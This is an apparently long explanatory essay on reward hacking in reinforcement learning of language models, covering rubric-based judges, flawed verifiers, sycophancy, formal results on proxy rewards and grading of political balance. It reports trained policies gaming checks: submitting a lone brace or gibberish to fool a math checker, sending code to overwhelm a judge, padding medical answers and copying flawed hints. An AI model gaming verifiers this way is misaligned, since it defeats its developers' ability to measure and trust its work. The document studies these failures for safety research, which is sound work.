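A rubric breaks a broad judgment, such as whether an answer about an illness is good, into smaller criteria, such as whether it lists at least three symptoms and whether it advises the reader to see a doctor. A judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. If these two criteria have weights of 3 and 1, an answer that meets only the first earns 0.75. Some rubrics also list undesirable features, and an answer earns points for avoiding them.

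The rubric and the judge together make up the verifier, and either can be flawed. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish flaws in the rubric from flaws in the judge in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, they trained one copy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The four runs otherwise used the same training settings.

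A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, applied the same rubrics to the same responses. Its verdicts did not affect training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected. This measure is similar to the hacked share, but it counts only new credits and individual criteria.

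| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits rejected by the panel, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits rejected by the panel, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply in both fields, while the panel's reward rose much less and then levelled off. With the strong judge, the two rewards stayed close together. Rejected credits grew in the same way when the researchers used the weak judge to train larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, on medical questions.

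As in the arithmetic experiments, the initial error rate poorly predicted what happened in training. On medical questions, the weak judge wrongly credited criteria in only 10.3% of its verdicts on the untrained model's responses, but the panel rejected 39% of the first new credits the judge gave during training.

Some of the rise might have occurred without any new gaming, because once a policy has learned to meet all the criteria it can meet without gaming, any further credit will tend to come from the judge's mistakes. But the policy trained with the weak judge also got worse later in training. Its score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.316. The weak judge's policy still finished above its starting score, so this run counts as reward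 hacking only under definitions that compare the final score with the best score during training.

To see how the judges went wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort 53,447 mistaken credits by cause. Three kinds of failure were about equally common:

- In 36.0% of cases, the response met only part of a compound criterion. For example, the rubric might ask for a drug's dose and its main side effect, and the judge might give full credit for the dose alone.
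- In 34.6%, the judge counted something that the response only implied. A response that says to discuss all medicines with the surgeon might get credit for saying to stop a particular drug before the operation.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a vague match. A general passage about blood changes in pregnancy might pass as an explanation of why the blood becomes more dilute.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy seems to have produced more of the kinds of responses that judges already misread, without discovering new ways to fool them. Many of those responses may have been honest but incomplete answers.

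The results for the strong judge need some caution. The researchers compared the models' verdicts with those of medical and scientific experts, using a measure on which 100 is perfect agreement. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong judge about 80, and the weak judge 74.5 to 76.3. The panel members hardly agreed with the experts more than the strong judge did, so some of the credits the panel rejected may have been correct. The researchers also did only one training run for each combination of field and judge.

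With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's reward had peaked, so it was no guide to when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't need a panel. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and they measure how much less probable those responses become when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to answer the same way without the rubric. In the four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward.

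### When the rubric leaves something out

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and compared its responses with the original model's. When the three panel models used the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions. When the same models judged the responses without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

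| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The researchers suggest that the cause is what rubrics usually contain. About 90% of the weight in their rubrics went to things a response should include, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to accuracy and things to avoid. This is understandable, since the points a good answer should cover are much easier to list than all the ways an answer might mislead or ramble.

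A policy can satisfy such a rubric by saying more. During training, average length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of incorrect claims rose along with the total number of claims. By the end, the policy met 42.5% of the criteria for including something, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the criteria for accuracy and avoidance, down from 51.6%. These are only correlations, and training with a more balanced rubric would be a better test of the explanation, which the researchers leave to future work.

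The size of the decline depends partly on how the second opinion was requested. The instructions for judging without a rubric listed conciseness as one of five qualities to rate, and called for scoring a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it counts heavily against long answers. The result also makes the HealthBench scores harder to interpret. HealthBench gives most of its weight to included content too, so a policy's score can rise while its answers get worse in ways the HealthBench rubrics mostly don't measure.

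Training with the strong judge reduced the fall in overall quality on medical questions from 2.26 points to 0.95, in a comparison across all four runs, and on scientific questions from 1.65 to 0.31. But even a strong judge can't penalise a fault that the rubric leaves out.

### Judges that check answers

Learned verifiers are also useful in mathematics, where rule-based checkers reject many correct answers because of their format. A language model can recognise that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same. In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) combined the two methods, checking each answer with rules first and then using a model to recheck any answer the rules rejected.

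At first this worked well. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with the rules alone, its best average score over six benchmarks was 55.1. With a small general-purpose reasoning model as a second verifier, the score rose to 58.3.

The researchers then fine-tuned that small model to be a better checker. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it now recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But after about 450 steps of training with the improved checker, the reward jumped while GPT-4o's grades of the same policy did not. Accuracy then dropped and training collapsed. The policy had learned to submit a single character, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish.

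The combined design did not prevent this. The rules correctly rejected the brace, but the answer then went to the model, which accepted it. A second check that can only overturn rejections will recover some correct answers, but it adds its own false positives to those of the rules.

Huang and colleagues then tested several checkers with 13 kinds of fake answer. Fine-tuning had raised the small model's acceptance of answers with a misleading opening, such as a claim that the answer is known to be correct, from 21.7% to 35.0%. But it had lowered acceptance of gibberish from 20.8% to 10.6%, even though gibberish was one of the policy's attacks. A fixed set of attacks may therefore poorly predict what a policy will find, since a policy needs only one attack that works reliably.

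More accurate checkers are not always easier to exploit, but accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how a checker will respond to answers that nobody would normally write. Two other checkers in the study were equally precise, with 90% of their acceptances correct, yet one accepted gibberish 18.1% of the time and the other never did. The robust one gives its verdict directly, while the vulnerable one reasons in writing first. The researchers suspect that a misleading answer can derail this reasoning.

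The same thing can happen when a judge is only one part of a stricter check. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on a simulated smartphone. Its verifier compares every action that changes something with a reference solution. It requires exact matches for details such as which email the agent replied to, and uses a judge for free text. In search tasks, the only action that changes anything is the message giving the user the answer, so the result depends almost entirely on the judge.

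When the researchers used an early version of this verifier for reinforcement learning, the agent exploited its weak spot. When asked which contact the user had the most events with, the agent replied with template code for counting the events instead of naming the contact. As training went on, the code became more complex and overwhelmed the judge, which accepted the messages. Adding a check on message style stopped the exploit in later runs.

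On 450 human-labelled trajectories, 99% of those the combined verifier accepted were correct, compared with 53% of those accepted by a judge alone. This strongly supports using exact checks wherever possible, though these figures also come from a fixed set of attempts.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judges used for rewards remain vulnerable to such failures even when they use advanced techniques when judging. Training a judge on suitably augmented data reduced the problem considerably.

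### Is sycophancy reward hacking?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users too much, often at the expense of accuracy. It may be the most familiar complaint about models that learn from human approval, but it is a borderline case of reward hacking.

Fein and colleagues took questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, added a wrong suggestion from the user, and checked how often the reward model switched to favouring the suggested answer. The rates ranged from 24% to 63%. A policy trained against such a reward model could earn more reward by agreeing with a mistaken user than by correcting the mistake. If the intended task is to answer correctly, such agreement can be called reward hacking because it exploits an error in the verifier, just as padding exploits a bias towards length.

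Some of the switching may have a different cause. When the user's suggestion was right, the older DeBERTa model favoured it only 60% of the time, about as often as when it was wrong, so the extra text seems to have disrupted the model's scoring in general. A model from the Allen Institute for AI gives clearer evidence of a preference for agreement. It favoured the user's answer 99.6% of the time when the user was right and 58% when the user was wrong.

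One argument against calling agreeable answers reward hacking is that the reward model may be correctly predicting what people prefer, since people may like being agreed with. Whether such an answer counts as an error depends on the intended task, as it does with a valid proof of a badly translated statement. Developers often want both accuracy and approval.

Agreement is also hard to separate from good behaviour, because a model should agree with a user who gives the right answer and may have good reason to change its answer when a user supplies new information. Fein and colleagues reduced a reward model's biases about length, hedging and position by removing a single direction from its internal activations. When they used the same method to reduce agreement with wrong suggestions, it had side effects such as less agreement with right ones.

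A sycophantic model may have learned the habit by imitating agreeable text rather than from its reward. Fein and colleagues measured bias in reward models, and their results don't show how much of it passes to a policy. Stronger evidence that the reward caused the sycophancy would come from a training run in which agreement with wrong suggestions grew along with the reward while accuracy fell, and in which that growth disappeared once the reward no longer favoured agreement.

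Sycophancy on factual questions fits the definition of reward hacking well when it grows because a verifier rewards it. Sycophancy on matters of taste and opinion is harder to classify, because there is no correct answer to compare with the user's view. Researchers can still test whether a verifier changes its score when the user's stated opinion changes, but they need a standard from outside the data to decide which score was wrong, as they do for judges of political balance.

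## Why the problem does not depend on the subject matter

Models have learned to exploit checks on logic puzzles, software repairs, mathematics and medical advice. The tricks differ because each depends on what a particular verifier fails to check, but the training loop is the same. This suggests that the risk comes from how developers produce the reward and use it in training, whatever the task is about.

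Wang and colleagues hypothesise that reward hacking is "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks", because very different responses can receive the same score and strong optimization then favours whichever are easiest to produce. But several training runs with faulty verifiers produced little or no gaming, so the weaker claim that reward hacking is a structural risk fits the evidence better.

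The argument for it has four premises:

1. The update depends on the quality of a response only through the reward.
2. When a good response has to meet many requirements, any verifier that developers can afford will accept some errors.
3. Training reinforces accepted errors just as it reinforces correct responses.
4. The training record alone cannot distinguish accepted errors from correct responses.

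Reward hacking arises in the same way whatever the subject, but the subject affects how good a verifier developers can build. The risk is much larger for medical advice than for chess, because medical advice lacks the exact rules that chess has.

### What the update depends on

If a real repair and a program that satisfies only the tests earn the same reward, the update treats them alike. Many training runs also include a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards a reference model. If the reference model rarely games the tests, the penalty should discourage gaming, and it does limit how much gaming can increase. Moya and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to show that at a KL divergence of K from the reference model, the probability of an accepted error can differ from the reference model's by at most √(K/2). With K = 0.02, accepted errors that start at 5% of responses can't exceed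 15%.

But the probability of a correct response could not rise by more than 10 percentage points either. Once K reaches 2, the inequality allows any change. The penalty restricts how far the policy moves, but it does not depend on whether the policy moves towards correct responses or away from them.

Developers can also add terms to the reward, such as a penalty for editing test files. This helps with faults they already know about, but the same argument applies to the combined score.

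### Why affordable verifiers accept errors

Even simple programs often can't be checked completely. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion of them per second would need almost 600 years. A test suite therefore tries only a few inputs. For an essay or a piece of advice, nobody can even list all the requirements.

Skalse and colleagues examined whether more reward always means more of something good when a verifier checks only part of a task but scores that part correctly. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, so the true reward is the number of clean rooms.

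Suppose the proxy reward counts only the attic. The robot then earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would prefer the latter, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy instead counts the attic and the bedroom, and the robot follows a fixed plan, then a plan that earns more proxy reward is never worse for the owner. Such a plan cleans at least one more of the counted rooms, which is worth 1 to the owner, and neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1.

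That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The first policy scores higher on the proxy reward, 1 to 0.9, but the second gives the owner 1.9 clean rooms on average instead of 1. The proxy can now rank policies by a small difference in what it counts, even when they differ much more in what it leaves out.

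Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy can assign any probabilities to its actions, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't remove the problem.

If a verifier only accepts or rejects, a single wrong answer that it accepts is enough to make the reward hackable. A policy that answers correctly half the time and otherwise writes something the verifier rejects has an expected reward of 0.5. If it instead writes the accepted wrong answer every time, its expected reward rises to 1 and its accuracy falls to 0.

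This makes the theorem very general but limits what it can establish about training. It applies equally to a verifier that accepts most wrong answers and to one that accepts a single wrong program in a billion. *Correlated Proxies* objects that the definition is too restrictive for this reason. The theorem proves that a harmful change of policy exists, but it does not show that training will make that change. Skalse and colleagues also show that useful unhackable proxies always exist when the number of policies is finite. They leave open whether a hackable proxy might be safe under limited optimization.

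*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which optimization causes harm. It models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an agent whose objective includes only some of them. The attributes all depend on the same limited resources. If the agent's optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because until then the agent can still move resources from it to an attribute that is rewarded.

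In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four values can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total can first rise to 20, with every value at 5. If no value can go below zero, revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each, and diversity and well-being at zero. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start, although the proxy has risen throughout.

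Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, the loss can be arbitrarily large if the omitted attributes can fall far enough. The main condition is that, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that unlimited gains in some attributes can't make up for unlimited losses in others. The theorem also assumes that the agent optimizes one fixed proxy indefinitely, which real training runs don't do.

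Omitting an attribute from the reward does less harm if it doesn't compete with the rewarded ones. If correct programs also tend to be readable, tests that ignore readability may do little harm. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, completeness rose while accuracy and conciseness fell, as one would expect if completeness competed with the other two.

Making the errors small doesn't always help either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an example with an intermediate goal that is useful only as a step toward a final goal worth a large reward M. After reaching the final goal, the agent has to spend a long time elsewhere before it can return. The proxy reward is accurate except that it gives M/20 at the intermediate goal. If each trip to the final goal takes 100 steps, for example, repeated trips earn M/100 per step, while staying at the intermediate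 goal earns M/20 per step. The best policy under the proxy therefore never goes on to the final goal. This one constructed case shows that a small error can be serious, but it doesn't show that small errors usually are.

### When accepted errors gain ground

Two responses with equal rewards in the same group get equal advantages, but they don't necessarily become more common at the same rate. The simplest case has one prompt and three possible responses: a correct one, an accepted error and a rejected one. The policy has a logit for each response, which is a number that training can change independently of the others. A higher logit makes that response more likely.

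Let p be the acceptance rate and q the hacked share, so the correct response has probability p(1 − q) and the accepted error has probability pq. Moya and colleagues study gradient flow, an idealised form of training with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. It raises the two logits at the rates

correct response: p(1 − q)(1 − p); accepted error: pq(1 − p).

The more common response rises faster because the policy writes it more often, so training reinforces it more often. Subtracting the first rate from the second gives the rate of change of the log-odds of accepted errors to correct responses:

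p(1 − p)(2q − 1).

This is positive only if q is greater than one half, so accepted errors gain on correct responses only if they start as the majority of accepted answers.

Suppose the policy starts with 20% correct responses, 5% accepted errors and 75% rejected responses. Solving the equations shows that when the acceptance rate reaches 90%, about 85% of responses are correct and 5% are accepted errors. The share of accepted responses that are errors has fallen from 20% to about 6%, although the verifier never penalised these errors. With the same verifier but the starting figures swapped, so that 5% are correct and 20% are accepted errors, the policy ends with about 85% accepted errors.

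The threshold of one half depends on there being one response of each kind. Suppose the policy can write the correct answer in ten ways, each with probability 2%, but writes the accepted error in only one way, with probability 5%. If each of these responses has its own logit, the same calculation shows that the error's share of accepted responses rises, even though it starts at only a fifth. This may favour simple tricks, since a trick that works on every problem often has one standard form.

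In a real model, responses also share parameters, so making one more likely changes the probabilities of others. Moya and colleagues derive a condition that includes this effect. For each group of responses, let s be the gradient of the log of the group's total probability, which points in the direction in parameter space that raises that probability fastest. With C for correct responses, E for accepted errors and N for rejected responses, the hacked share grows if and only if

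(s_E − s_C) · (s_C − s_N) + q‖s_E − s_C‖² > 0.

The first term, called leakage, can be positive or negative. It is positive when moving away from rejected responses and towards correct ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. The second term, called hack bias, is never negative, and it grows with the share of accepted responses that are errors. In the three-response case, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q, which gives the threshold of one half.

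Leakage can make penalizing near misses harmful. Suppose most of the rejected programs are genuine repairs that fail because of a typo. They resemble working repairs, so training the policy to avoid them may also discourage working repairs, while leaving code that only satisfies the tests unaffected.

Moya and colleagues tested this effect in a small simulated task in which the policy chooses from a fixed list of responses. Each response has numerical features that influence its probability. One feature averages −1 for correct responses and +1 for accepted errors. They varied this feature's average among rejected responses while keeping the initial acceptance rate at two thirds and the initial hacked share at 30%.

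| Average for rejected responses | Hacked share above which errors gain at the start | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | Any share | Rose briefly, then fell |
| −0.5 | 25% | Rose, then fell |
| +0.5 | 75% | Rose throughout |

The middle column follows from their formulas. The initial policy and the verifier's error rate were the same in all three cases, so neither was enough to predict the result.

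The change in correctness also depended on the hacked share at the start of training. With the rejected average at −0.5, correctness rose throughout when that share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell throughout when it was 50%. A small neural network that learned its own features showed the same three patterns. The condition describes only the current moment, because the gradients and the hacked share both change during training.

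### A language model that learned the wrong answer

Moya and colleagues also trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a task in which they could check every answer exactly. The prompt gives a rule for replacing digits, such as 1 → 12 and 2 → 21, and six digits to replace. For 112212, the correct answer is 121221211221. The verifier checks only the last two digits. Each prompt also contains a hint that ends in the correct two digits but has at least one mistake before them, so the model can pass by copying it.

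Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model to imitate a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, with 16 responses per round. Averaged over five runs, acceptance on test prompts rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs followed this pattern, as did five more that started from a different mixture of examples.

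This is a very clear case of reward hacking, but the set-up made it likely. The researchers had taught the model to copy the hint, and accepted errors already made up 56.2% of accepted responses before GRPO began (61.2% in the second set of runs). The experiment shows that training can amplify an exploit that is already common. It doesn't show a model discovering one, or test what happens when accepted errors start as a small minority.

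### What the training record leaves open

In the digit experiment, the researchers could see correctness falling because they had the full answers. The verifier's scores alone would have looked like a success. Moya and colleagues prove that this limit is general. They consider a record of every prompt, response and verdict, plus the policy's parameters and gradients, but no other information about correctness.

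The proof compares different intended tasks that fit the same verdicts. Suppose one developer wants all twelve digits to be right, and another cares only about the last two. If they use the same verifier, starting model and random choices, their runs will produce identical responses, rewards and updates. At the end, the model is right 99.4% of the time for one developer and 2.2% of the time for the other, yet their records are the same. Three limits follow for any method that uses only the record:

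- It can't reliably detect whether there are any accepted errors.
- Even if it knows that errors exist, it can't guarantee to identify them. For any accepted response, two opposite labels fit the record, and the method will be wrong at least half the time under one of them.
- It can't guarantee to make accepted errors rarer without also making correct responses rarer. If the labels of the two groups were exchanged, the same update would have the opposite effect.

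These results assume that the verifier is fixed, that it accepts every correct response, and that nothing else is known about which accepted responses are correct. The limits still hold if the verifier rejects some correct responses, because this only increases the number of possible labels.

One objection to that assumption is that a programmer who reads the record and finds code that returns the expected value for each test input will recognise the trick immediately. Moya and colleagues accept this, and say their results don't mean every monitor fails on every task. But the programmer recognises the trick by knowing what the program was supposed to do, and this knowledge comes from outside the record. The correction Moya and colleagues propose also relies on outside information, which it gets from audits of accepted responses.

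Automatic warning signs also depend on outside knowledge, though less visibly. Mahmoud and colleagues needed grades from their panel of stronger models to show that their signal for when to stop training was related to quality. A developer who uses the signal on a new task without such a panel has to assume that the same relationship holds.

### Faulty verifiers compared with an exact one

In most experiments on reward hacking, the standard of correctness is itself a larger test suite, a panel of models or another reward model. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task whose true score a program can compute exactly. A model has to explain why a security policy allowed or blocked an action. Each case has ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role, and there are 124,416 possible cases.

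Because the list of cases is finite, the program can find every smallest set of features that settles a decision. It then scores an explanation on how well it cites the features that matter and leaves out those that don't, with 1 as a perfect score. The researchers made seven faulty versions of this verifier and used each to train Qwen3-4B for 150 steps, while the exact verifier scored the same responses without affecting the training. Before training, the model scored 0.731 on policies it had not seen.

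| Verifier | Its fault | How often it prefers the worse explanation | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Doesn't penalise needless features | 21% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | The same fault, with a different formula | 13% | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 50% | 0.714 |
| Noisy, 5% | Misreads 5% of features at random | 4% | 0.821 |
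| Noisy, 15% | Misreads 15% of features at random | 14% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noisy, 30% | Misreads 30% of features at random | 31% | 0.641 |
| Merged features | Can't tell some similar features apart | 3% | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated policy | Lacks one of the policy's rules | 2–4% | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Misreads some explanations | 9% | 0.865 |

(Two scores mean two training runs. The researchers measured the judge's 9% on the training policies and the other percentages on a separate set of test explanations.)

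With the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers, the model learned to pad its explanations. In one example, it cited eight features when only three affected the decision. By the end of one sufficiency run, the verifier's average score was 0.940, but the true score had fallen to 0.667. The medical policies in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment also learned to include more, under rubrics that gave little weight to what an answer should leave out. The two tasks have almost nothing in common except that both reward including things and penalize adding too much only weakly or not at all.

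The outcome-only verifier caused a different problem, leaving the model with nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. Nearly all the model's decisions were right, so every response in a group usually got the same reward.

The last three verifiers in the table were flawed but did little or no measurable harm. GRPO compares responses within a group, so a model can still learn well from wrong scores if the better response usually gets the higher score. For example, the outdated policy lowered the scores of both good and bad explanations, but the good ones still received larger advantages.

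Arunkumar and colleagues also distinguish optimistic verifiers, whose scores are too high on average, from pessimistic ones, whose scores are too low. Optimistic verifiers did about 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones, after adjusting for how often a verifier preferred the worse explanation and how many steps produced an update. A plausible reason is that an optimistic verifier gives the model an easy way to earn extra reward, while a pessimistic one mostly fails to reward good responses.

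When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software, two models and several training settings, the sufficiency verifier led to lower true scores than the exact one in all ten comparisons, and by more than two standard errors in seven. But the loss was smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with 0.218 originally, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage, by a factor of 3.2 (95% interval 1.0 to 10.5). All the models had about 4 billion parameters, and attempts to train on real security policies were inconclusive because the task was too easy.

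### Capability and sudden shifts

A verifier that works for one model may fail for a more capable one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave an early demonstration in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using four reinforcement learning environments they built with faulty rewards. They varied the agents' capability through model size, training time, the precision of their actions and the noise in their observations. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. In some cases, the agent's behaviour changed in kind once it passed a certain level of capability, and the true reward dropped sharply. According to Skalse and colleagues, reward hacking occurred in only five of the nine settings that Pan and colleagues tried, even though the rewards were designed to be faulty.

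Later experiments with language models are partly consistent with this. Arunkumar and colleagues first trained a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, from a starting score of 0.672, and the sufficiency verifier did no clear harm. When they started from a better version with a score of 0.764, the loss rose from 0.017 to 0.087. Huang and colleagues' mathematics policy also began gaming its checker suddenly, after about 450 training steps.

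More capability can also reduce gaming, because a model that can do the task can succeed without a trick. That may be why the full GPT-5 took so few shortcuts on the train puzzles. Gaming probably depends on whether a model becomes able to find the exploit before it becomes able to solve the problem. That order may differ from task to task, so there is little reason to expect one capability threshold for all of them.

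### Runs in which gaming did not grow

Training increased gaming little or not at all with Zhang's leaky programming tests, EleutherAI's planted weaknesses, or the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment.

The update formula implies that training reinforces accepted errors just as it reinforces correct responses. These results are consistent with that, but they show that it isn't enough on its own to make gaming grow. Training can't reinforce an exploit that the policy never writes, which may explain the result of EleutherAI's experiment. It may also strengthen correct responses faster than errors, as in the three-response case when errors start as a minority. Egashira and colleagues saw something similar when rare trigger phrases disappeared even though the verifier rewarded them. Training also has little to amplify when a fault in the verifier rarely changes which response scores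 higher.

When a verifier accepts an error and gives it the same reward as a correct response, the reward does not favor the correct one. The outcome then depends on other factors, such as which of the two the policy already writes more often and how they share parameters. These factors can change during a run, and developers don't control them directly. Gaming is therefore a structural risk, but it won't necessarily grow in any particular run.

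An average can also hide growth in gaming on particular problems. Moya and colleagues note that an overall trend needn't hold for every prompt. Suppose a policy solves each of nine problems half the time and never games them. On a tenth, harder problem, it writes a correct answer in 0.1% of attempts and a trick that passes in 1%. The trick makes up only about 0.2% of accepted responses overall, but about 91% of those on the hard problem. If training affected each problem separately, as in the three-response case, the trick would displace the correct answer on that problem while the average still looked excellent.

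## Political content as a test of the argument

If reward hacking comes from the verifier rather than the subject matter, training a model on political questions should fail in the same ways as training it on medical advice or logic puzzles. Many people expect politics to be a special case, with good reason. There is no answer key for a fair response to a question about abortion. The people and models that grade responses have political leanings. Developers face pressure from governments, customers and the press, and may care more about looking balanced than being balanced. Under these conditions, a model might learn to please its graders because there is nothing else to learn from the training.

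Both views predict some gaming in political training, so finding it doesn't show which view is right. Changing the content or the verifier can help distinguish them. If political content is the cause, the same training procedure should do much less harm with commercial or technical content, and changing the verifier should make little difference while the content stays political. If the verifier is the cause, similar failures should appear with other content, and each political failure should match something the verifier rewards or fails to detect.

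### How developers score political answers

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly through character training, which uses reinforcement learning to reward responses that come close to a list of written traits. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives several political traits. One is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. A response with no content would satisfy that trait perfectly, though other traits include explaining different perspectives with nuance.

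To measure the result, Anthropic gives a model pairs of requests that take opposite sides of the same issue. A grader checks whether the two responses are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also records whether the model acknowledged opposing views and whether it refused. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, Anthropic's two models scored 94% and 95% for even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

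Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness verdicts, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. High agreement shows that the model graders are consistent, but they could be consistently wrong if they share blind spots.

The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* compares grades from Claude and GPT-5 on 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one response sounded helpful and neutral but only observed that the issue was complex and that people had different perspectives. It also passed some pairs in which one side received a clearer and better-supported argument. The Claude grader marked these pairs as uneven. Nobody trained a model on GPT-5's grades in this check, but a model trained on them could earn full reward for a vague answer.

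OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes a different approach and scores single responses. Its test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, each topic with five versions that range from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, looks for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
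- amplifying the user's political stance;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more fully when the user has not asked for a one-sided answer;
- refusing a political question without a valid reason.

A score of 0 means no bias and 1 means extreme bias. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. To check the grader, OpenAI wrote reference responses that illustrate its published rules for model behaviour, and even these do not score zero. The five faults include refusals, but a bland answer that technically responds to the question could avoid them all. OpenAI published only a simplified version of the grader's instructions, and the full version may penalise such answers.

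### An empty answer that earns full marks

The simplest way to score balance is to compare a model's responses to the two sides. Suppose one prompt asks for the best case for gun control and another asks for the best case for gun rights. A judge rates the strength of each case from 0 to 10, and the symmetry score is 1 minus a tenth of the difference. Cases rated 8 and 6 score 0.8. If the model tells both users that the issue is complex and that people disagree, both responses get 0, so the symmetry score is a perfect 1.

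Now suppose GRPO samples four pairs of responses. The table compares a reward based on the symmetry score alone with one that multiplies symmetry by helpfulness, which is the average rating divided by 10.

| Ratings of the two cases | Symmetry | Advantage | Symmetry × helpfulness | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 8 | 0.9 | +0.45 | 0.765 | +1.07 |
| 8 and 6 | 0.8 | −0.45 | 0.560 | +0.35 |
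| 9 and 6 | 0.7 | −1.34 | 0.525 | +0.22 |
| 0 and 0 | 1.0 | +1.34 | 0 | −1.64 |

Rewarding symmetry alone reinforces the empty pair most strongly and discourages two of the three real attempts, while rewarding the product discourages only the empty pair. The calculation doesn't depend on the topic being guns. A shop that wanted equally good descriptions of two phones, but rewarded only equality, would reinforce the same kind of empty answer.

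### Training with two judges

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward designed to block this shortcut. The researchers, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, were concerned about covert bias, in which a model takes no open position but treats the two sides differently. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise two religions, for example, it wrote a long list of harms for Christianity but declined to make a blanket attack on Islam.

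Political Consistency Training (PCT) uses GRPO to train Qwen3-14B on 1,000 prompts based on Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. Half of the prompts ask how good or bad something is, such as gun control or strict abortion bans. A helpfulness judge scores each response from 0 to 5. Gibberish gets 0, a refusal gets 1, and a well-evidenced answer that takes a position and addresses strong objections gets 5.

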